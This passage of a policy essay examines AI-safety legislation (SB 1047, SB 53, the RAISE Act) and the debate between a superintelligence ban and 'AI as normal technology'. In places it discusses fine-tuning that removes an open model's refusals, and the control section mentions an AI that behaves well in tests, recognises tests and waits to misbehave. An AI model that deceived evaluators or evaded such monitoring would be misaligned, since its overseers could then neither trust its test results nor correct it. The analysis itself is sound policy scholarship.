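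Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a more limited case for SB 1047 in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Fei-Fei Li. He supported the bill partly because nobody had offered another serious proposal for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks, and he welcomed discussion of alternatives. Marcus backed it despite being well known for arguing that language models are much less capable than their makers believe.

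In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked Newsom to sign the bill, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Nineteen signatories worked at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, all companies that opposed the bill, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

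Hinton endorsed their letter, and LeCun criticised the bill's supporters the next day. He blamed their "distorted view" on inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", VentureBeat reported. People who work at a laboratory may well overestimate its progress, but they also see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not. 37 of the signatories were publicly contradicting their own employers, so loyalty to the company is a poor explanation of why they signed. That number is weak evidence of opinion inside these companies, since employees who opposed the bill had no reason to sign.

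### The case against it

On 6 August, Li published the best-known attack on SB 1047 by a scientist, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). She did not say that catastrophe was impossible, and she asked for a different kind of legislation. She had three main objections. Developers would be liable for misuse they could not predict. A compulsory "kill switch" would deter programmers from building on open models, because someone might delete those models. And universities, which depend on open models for teaching and research, would suffer most.

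Li was partly wrong about the shutdown rule. In June the Assembly committee had already written that the open-source community could "rest easy", because developers would have to shut down only models they controlled. The rule's June wording was less clear, since one of its three items still read "a covered model". The final text limited all shutdowns of released models to those the developer controlled. Li's fear of deletion also had some basis when she wrote, because earlier versions of the bill let a court order a model deleted after harm or an imminent threat. The August amendments removed that provision.

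No university was training $100 million models, and Li accepted that academic models fell below SB 1047's threshold. But she worried that the bill would cover them if public investment grew, and that companies would publish fewer models for academics to study. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. This was close to the public investment she wanted, though the legislature would still have had to fund it.

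Li also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, a point the present-harms critics might have made. Wiener told Goldman that other bills dealt with those problems and that "you can't do everything in one bill". This is a fair answer, as long as legislators have time for the other bills too.

Ng raised a more fundamental objection in *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (TIME, 2024), published after the August amendments. He argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the general-purpose technology alone. The same model can power a medical device, a chatbot or a political deepfake, and its developer cannot determine which a customer will build. In an earlier essay, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the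 motor.

The comparison works well for most uses of AI. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can demand evidence that it works, and a regulator can inspect the tool without knowing much about the underlying model. But the comparison works badly for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants to release a pathogen will not ask a regulator to approve that use, and releasing one is already illegal. Most motors give a bomb-maker nothing that is hard to buy, but if a model provides expertise that an attacker could not get elsewhere, its developer may be the only party able to prevent the attack.

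Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also opposed the bill, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Russell, who supported it, works at the same university. LeCun stressed the economic damage. The Nation (2024) quoted him as saying that Meta would be fine without open-source AI, but that "AI start-ups will just die". His argument assumes that companies such as Meta would stop publishing their models' weights, which depended largely on who would have to pay if somebody modified a published model and used it to do harm.

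### Who is liable for a modified model?

SB 1047 raised the question of what liability a developer would have if someone else modified its model and used it to cause mass deaths. For example, a developer could spend $200 million training a model above the threshold and then publish the weights. The model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, but a stranger could download it and spend $50,000 on fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new data) to remove the refusals and add specialist knowledge. If the stranger then used the model to make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, the stranger would be guilty of murder under ordinary criminal law.

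Under the first draft of SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for guarding against dangerous modifications of any size, even if another company spent $1 billion rebuilding the model. Whoever modified the model had no duties under the bill. A "derivative model" included any modified copy, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The developer had to rule out that possibility or adopt reasonable safeguards against it.

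A developer that had certified its model as safe was not automatically liable, because the certification was unreasonable only if the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. But a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the safeguards from a published model. When the bill still used the term "hazardous capability", Ng had good reason to write that no builder could ensure that nobody would misuse a model in this way.

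Wiener promised to limit this responsibility so that a developer would not be liable once someone else had "significantly" fine-tuned the model, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is ‘not looking to cover startups’*. The legislature first set the threshold at a quarter of the computing power used for the original training, and later at 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold became responsible for a new model.

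The Assembly committee pointed out that this rule would leave the original developer to guarantee the model's safety against any amount of fine-tuning up to the limit, and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, according to which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. But OpenAI's own guidance suggested that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or at most about 200,000 tokens. On these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as many tokens as the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning that takes very little computing can make a large difference to what a model will do.

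The August amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model and passed both limits would have counted as the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. The original developer would have faced much less legal risk, though its own protocol would still have had to consider how people might use its model to create another dangerous one.

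The stranger with $50,000 was far below both limits and had no duties under the final text. Supporters accepted that for small fine-tunes like this one, as Zvi wrote, "the original developer is still responsible". But the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care or broken another duty, and that its model had materially enabled the attack. The model would not have met that test if the attacker could easily have managed without it, or if it had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

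The final text included among a model's derivatives a copy fine-tuned below the computing limit at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a stranger's cheaper copy was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, which the drafters probably did not intend. The gap would probably not have protected the developer, because the original model was itself covered and could have materially enabled the harm. The developer's tests also had to consider later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

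The amendments addressed much of the objection. Hobbyists who adapted a model took on no duties, nobody had to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, and a developer who took reasonable care would not be liable if a stranger used the model to commit a crime. People who still described SB 1047 as a ban on open-weight models in September 2024 were wrong about the text.

Part of the objection still applied after the amendments, because the bill could have prevented some open releases and the risk of a lawsuit might have discouraged others that were safe. A company that offers its model only through its own website can watch for misuse, add safeguards and close accounts, but it can do none of this once it has published the weights. If its tests showed that cheap fine-tuning would turn the model into a competent assistant for making weapons, reasonable care might require it not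 to publish the weights at all. SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported that some critics still expected the amended bill to harm open-source projects.

Bengio largely accepted this consequence. He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, which violated its developer's terms, but the developer could never take the model back. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Zvi was blunter, and thought that a developer should not release a model if doing so would negligently risk catastrophe.

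Here the two sides disagreed about risk as well as law. A rule that stops some releases is worth a great deal if publishing a model's weights gives attackers substantial new help, but if attackers gain little, it mainly deprives start-ups and universities of useful tools. The August amendments could not settle how much attackers would gain, because that depends on what future models can do.

Zvi pointed out that victims could already sue a negligent developer under existing law. SB 1047 would have added published protocols to use as evidence and given the attorney general clear authority to sue. Because developers were already liable for negligence, the claim that the bill would suddenly expose them to ruin is weaker. But American courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's crime, so requiring developers to plan for dangerous modifications might have changed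 the outcome of some cases.

Scott Aaronson suspected that opponents cared less about the bill's details than about the precedent. *In Support of SB 1047* suggested that the most intelligible reason to oppose such a modest bill was fear of what would follow once legislators accepted that people worried about AI catastrophes deserved a hearing. Aaronson added that the same argument would work against any AI regulation. His theory explains why concessions won over so few critics, but it fits Li less well, since she went on to help the state design another law.

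### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 without siding with the extinction sceptics. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", a passage the California Assembly later quoted in an analysis of SB 53. He also wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

Newsom rejected the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to follow evidence about what AI systems could do and how their capabilities were developing.

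These reasons support different policies. The worry about small models supports a law that also covers them, while the complaint about basic tasks resembles Ng's case for regulating applications. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only large models, so if such a law gives the public a false sense of security, SB 53 does too.

The request for evidence is easier to defend, but it creates what people in this field call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may regulate a danger that never appears, but if it waits for firm evidence, that evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Disclosure partly addresses this problem, because companies have to reveal what they know before anyone decides whether to restrict them.

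### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop rules for AI. She led a working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June.

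The group recommended more transparency from developers, independent assessment of risks, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Its guiding principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies may keep developing models but outsiders need enough information to check the companies' safety claims.

The group also took catastrophic risk more seriously than Li's article had suggested it would. The draft advised legislators to consider dangers nobody had yet observed, and noted that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without waiting for one to explode. The group was unsure whether those who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. This resembles the argument that a small probability can justify action when the possible loss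 is large enough. The group used it mainly to support gathering information, whereas Bengio and Hinton had used similar reasoning to support a duty not to release dangerous models.

SB 53 followed these recommendations in part. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents. In its *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), Encode, an advocacy group that had also sponsored SB 1047, linked the bill's whistleblower rules to the working group's report. The working group had suggested that protection might extend beyond reports of broken laws. Under SB 53, employees can report both violations of the act and evidence of catastrophic risk to the authorities.

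The table compares the first and final versions of SB 1047 with the law that California eventually adopted.

| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | Allowed, if the developer follows its own framework |
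| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer had certified the model as safe | Required for models under the developer's control | Not required |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of development costs excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of computing costs, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

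In SB 53, the legislature left out the parts of SB 1047 that had caused most of the conflict. If a stranger modifies a developer's model and uses it as a weapon, SB 53 does not make the developer liable for the deaths. The developer could still face a penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to report the incident or making false statements about the risk. Liability for modified models is left to ordinary negligence law, as it was before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

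SB 53's penalties are also far smaller than SB 1047's. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Legislators also dropped a requirement in an earlier version of SB 53 for independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly noted in a later analysis that they had changed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute.

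Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed SB 53 in a joint statement when Newsom signed it, saying that it moved the state towards the transparency their report had recommended. Other supporters included Anthropic, whose request for amendments had changed SB 1047, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for researchers. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that SB 53 would provide "all the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". That is too optimistic, because the law lets developers choose most of their own tests.

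Opposition to SB 53 came mainly from business groups, and fewer prominent researchers campaigned against it than against SB 1047. Ng continued to object to state laws on AI models. In 2025 he regretted that Congress had dropped a proposal to suspend such laws, and criticised a New York bill that he said made unreasonable demands of developers to prevent theoretical harms.

That bill was the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025 with support from Hinton and Bengio. The original text was stricter than SB 53 because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian law. As in California, the legislature had first passed a bill banning dangerous releases, but the law eventually signed was mainly about disclosure. New York's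 law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

### Agreement on disclosure without agreement on catastrophe

Li and Bengio publicly disagreed about SB 1047 in August 2024. A year later, she had helped to write the principles behind SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and he was supporting a similar one in New York. Neither had to change their mind about whether to regulate, because both had always wanted some regulation. Li had objected mainly to SB 1047's liability provisions, its shutdown rule and its effect on open models, and SB 53 contained little that would raise those objections.

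Disclosure is easier to agree on because it costs little. To pass the test set out earlier, a law has to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than its cost divided by the loss (C ÷ L). If the loss is $1 billion, the amount of damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a law that costs $50 million has to reduce the probability by more than five percentage points, while one that costs $1 million has to reduce it by just over a tenth of a point. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely can therefore consistently reject the expensive law and accept the cheap one.

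Supporters of binding limits hope that published tests and incident reports will reveal a danger early enough to act on it, while sceptics can hope that the same reports will show the fears to be exaggerated. Both can therefore support disclosure without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Not every sceptic does, however. Ng did not want states to make special rules for models, even rules much milder than SB 1047. Other sceptics accept transparency but would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict models, an approach they call resilience.

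The hardest case is a disclosure that reveals a serious danger. Suppose a company finds that its next model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but its own framework allows release with safeguards that outside experts consider weak. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessment but gives California no power to stop the release. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to block it. Several of the 2026 federal bills would give national officials a similar power.

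## Two opposite proposals of 2025: prohibit superintelligence, or treat AI as normal technology

Three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a far more drastic measure than either Californian bill. Six months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in an essay that people could keep control of AI without drastic laws. The two proposals start from opposite forecasts, and their supporters give legislators opposite advice on what to do while experts disagree.

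### The call for a prohibition

The ban on developing superintelligence would last until most scientists agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Developers could still build and sell less capable AI.

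Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were the best-known AI researchers to sign. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, also signed, though he would have worded the statement differently. Another signatory was the economist Daron Acemoğlu, whose work on technology and inequality Narayanan and Kapoor cite in support of their own view. The statement later collected more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most signatories are not AI researchers, so the total does not show how opinion in the field divides.

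The institute also published a poll of Americans. Hardin reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because someone who rejects the status quo may want only a disclosure law. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

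Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 extinction statement. They probably did not sign the new one, since the institute's announcement names actors and a duke among the signatories but none of the three. The 2023 statement did not commit their companies to anything, but the new one would outlaw what its preamble calls the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, criticised the statement in detail. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. But he believes a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

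### Objections to the ban and the replies

The blogger Zvi signed the statement and recorded the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball complained that nobody would enjoy signing a version that spelled out how the ban would work. Tegmark replied that reformers had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what superintelligence is. They later debated the statement on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira.

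Tegmark is right that people can agree on an aim before anyone drafts a law, but a statute has to specify what is illegal, and the meaning of "superintelligence" shifts easily. The institute's announcement used a less demanding definition than the statement did: AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A model could meet it by excelling at mathematics, programming and translation, yet be unable to run a company. When Sanders and Casar turned the idea into a bill, they included systems that only match human performance. According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". Under that definition, the statement would ban products already on sale.

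Zvi suggested a narrower reading, in which governments should stop an action if it has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This would leave most current work alone, but a regulator would have to estimate the chance before training began, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

The conditions for lifting the ban also troubled Ball. He would have stayed silent if the statement had said superintelligence should never be built, but he did not see how research could continue under a ban that lasted "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. One supporter thought developers could prove safety before building. Zvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers to reduce the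 risk to an acceptable level instead. The statement's wording allows for his view, since it requires scientific consensus, which scientists can reach without proof. But they would have to base that consensus on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently.

Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders see a significant chance of human extinction. That description is too mild, because the statement would forbid the development itself. Medicines law also requires a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it, but the company can make and test the drug before approval.

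Enforcement is a harder problem. If one country stops and others continue, a ban may only change who builds superintelligence first. Ball thought preventing this would take a global body with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse than the danger. Scott Alexander, another blogger, questioned whether a ban would need such a body and asked why, even if it did, that would be worse than doing nothing. Other supporters of a ban pointed out that governments already ban dangerous technologies without one.

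Inspectors could start with the hardware. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, in data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. But inspection gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. A system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 five years later, which is below the thresholds in both American and European law. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller facilities. The comparison with child labour also fails here, because a law that prevents 99% of child labour is a great success, but a single hidden project could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

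Other critics think the statement would base law on a fantasy. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence back to 1990s science fiction and call its continued influence on debate a scandal. LeCun objected on technical grounds, because he thought language models were heading for a dead end, and called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about such AI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Russell supports the ban but has also warned of an AI investment bubble, so supporters of the ban don't necessarily believe the industry's promises.

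Zvi answered this objection by arguing that if superintelligence is many years away, as several opponents believed, a reasonable ban would stop almost nothing for the next few years. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the ban both pointless and ruinous. But even a ban on something impossible would be a burden, because officials would still have to inspect laboratories and decide which projects came too close.

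### Capability and power

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, the most developed case against building policy around superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously over several decades while people remained in charge. They do not predict that AI will stop improving. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought the essay new admirers, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers might have misunderstood it.

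"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge have made them vastly more powerful. On this view, AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, and it makes little sense to ask whether AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

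The usual fear about losing control of AI is that a system will gain power as it becomes more capable, then use that power against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and do, however capable they become.

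In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly surpass people at many important tasks. Fast calculation gives AI an advantage at chess, but no amount of intelligence can remove the role of chance in an election. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

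The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It saw no reason why human performance should be the limit of possible skill, since human forecasters had improved markedly within a generation. It also found the doubts about the word "intelligence" unhelpful. It argued that nobody doubts Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even if people disagree about whether he was cleverer than Einstein, and that a large enough gap between AI and humans would be just as obvious.

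Despite this reply, capability and power are still different things. A brilliant prisoner has little power, and so does a model with no access to anything important. But this difference keeps a capable model safe only if people withhold access, and companies have strong commercial reasons to grant it.

### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect access to grow slowly. They separate inventing a method from developing products and from the changes people make to use those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, since losing a practice game does no harm.

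In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that test results overstate AI's effect on the world. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was weak evidence of its ability to practise law, because a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk, Narayanan accepted that AI could learn to handle unusual cases by itself, but thought it would often have to do so inside real organisations, which takes time.

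AI Futures objected that this picture depends on cautious institutions. A hospital may spend years approving a tool for predicting sepsis while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their phones. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Hours of use can also understate AI's influence, since an official might settle a tariff policy in a single session.

The group's more important point is that, in its scenario, the first users who matter are governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies. It expected that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, doing the research that produces better AI. An AI company can use its own model for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

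Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this. They thought automation of AI research would increase gradually, and that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. This seems right for most economic effects, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system could cause damage from inside the company that built it before any customer adopted it. They also left military AI out of the essay, and with it one of the group's three decisive users.

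### Control without solving alignment

No one knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system will share its developers' aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage without such a guarantee, much as they run banks without being certain that every employee is honest. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic cut-offs can stop it. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a system gets access only to what its task requires.

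"AI as Normal Technology" applies similar reasoning to misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. A model that refuses all such requests is useless for marketing, but one that accepts them helps some criminals. Email filters and secure browsers work better because they look for the attack itself, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

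In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no company would give such a system so much responsibility. They argue that a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

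AI Futures agreed that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, because they gain time, but doubted that they would work on something much more capable. Good passwords will stop an ordinary thief, but an intelligence agency must also check that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The argument about early failures is strongest for a system that misbehaves openly. Passing many tests is much weaker evidence of safety if the system can recognise a test.

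The two sides also disagree about how to handle a risk that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Astronomers once gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war different because more observation would not reveal whether it will happen.

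This distinction is weaker than it looks. AI Futures noted that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalled early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to act on. An asteroid with a 2% chance of impact is a good reason to prepare, even if better measurements will probably show that it will miss.

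### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open weights to restrict who may have powerful models.

To attack with a biological weapon, for example, someone needs information, materials, equipment and practical skill. Under nonproliferation, the government tries to keep a model that could supply the information out of the attacker's hands. Under resilience, it makes companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, tracks dangerous materials, and pays experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

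If society relies on keeping a model secret, nonproliferation can fail all at once, because one theft or a cheaper training method may give every attacker the capability. Restrictions also leave fewer companies in control of the technology, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depends on it. Defenders also need good models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Some people who expect serious attacks agree. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could help terrorists and that even one attack could be catastrophic, but rejects strict nonproliferation as the answer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, allows that their policies may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is abnormally dangerous, it is especially important not to slow down defenders.

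Resilience also has limits. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a small hospital may take years to replace its equipment, and a new vaccine takes months even in an emergency. If a dangerous capability spreads faster than such defenses can be put in place, delaying its release could save many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. This holds only as long as models do not provide practical help that a search engine cannot.

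### The regulation Narayanan and Kapoor accept

The essay does not argue against regulation. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, noted that the essay's reasoning does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than extinction. Their view is close to that of the present-harms critics, but they expect AI to become much more useful than those critics generally do.

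In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified what they would oppose. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but not of safety, and thought AI risks justified "extraordinary" action, including limits on what companies may release. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, proposed three signs of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs.

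The table draws on both essays.

| Measure | Their view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | For | Useful whether or not AI proves normal |
| Safety rules for sectors such as cars and aviation | For | Makes companies bear the cost of accidents |
| Voluntary testing before release | Acceptable if done well | Gives defenders time to prepare |
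| Export controls on chips | A modest measure on which reasonable people differ | Does little to stop dangerous capabilities spreading |
| Licences to build or release powerful models | Against | Concentrates power, and criminals can ignore them |
| Bans on open-weight models | Against | Takes tools away from defenders and researchers |

"AI as Normal Technology" also lists compulsory audits among the measures that both sides of the debate can support. This would go further than SB 53, because California's legislature removed an audit requirement from that bill. The paper's sharpest disagreement with supporters of binding limits is therefore over whether developers should need permission to build or release a model.

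They had a historical reason for caution. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They think nuclear controls have worked better partly because the enriched uranium needed for a bomb is hard to obtain. They think that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most months behind the best.

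### What changed in 2026

The May essay spelled out a limit to the argument from slow adoption. An attacker does not have to reorganise a factory or retrain a workforce to do harm, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Safety depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan expected defenders to do well in the long run, as they had with earlier tools for finding software flaws, but warned that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk in the meantime. They even accepted that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time.

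Their position on self-improvement has also shifted. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of a sudden leap and saw no need to plan beyond the world they had described. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He took the possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". The condition is substantial because AI Futures expects that break.

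In November Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that STABL would measure AI's progress towards self-improvement to give early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, and the three planned to repeat the tests with better models. They still expected human organisations to set the pace of change. But the paper gives little support for taking "normal" to mean that governments can relax. It calls resilience the most neglected defence and says that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change".

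Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have followed few of their recommendations. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the weakness of American government for the appeal of simpler measures against AI companies. A supporter of restrictions could reasonably reply that a policy has to work with the government a country actually has.

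### What should a legislature do when experts disagree?

Disagreement has opposite effects under the two proposals. The superintelligence statement would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that development is safe, so enough dissenters could prolong it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last, and they hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a standard that would let enough dissenters prevent a ban.

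They also reject cost-benefit tests like the one set out earlier, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. Restrictions might also make society more fragile, so p₁, the chance of catastrophe with the law, could be higher than p₀, the chance without it.

This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it does not spare a legislature the decision. Let q be the chance that advanced AI proves very hard to control, A the harm that a restriction would prevent in that case, and B the harm that the restriction would do if AI proves normal. On this simple test, the restriction is worthwhile if

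q × A > (1 − q) × B.

If A and B are equal, q has to exceed 50%, but if A is 99 times as large as B, q has to exceed only 1%. A legislature that leaves models unrestricted is also implicitly acting on a view of these quantities. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object that counting every possible future life can make A so large that almost any restriction passes. But B is uncertain too, and a strong presumption of liberty can make almost any restriction fail.

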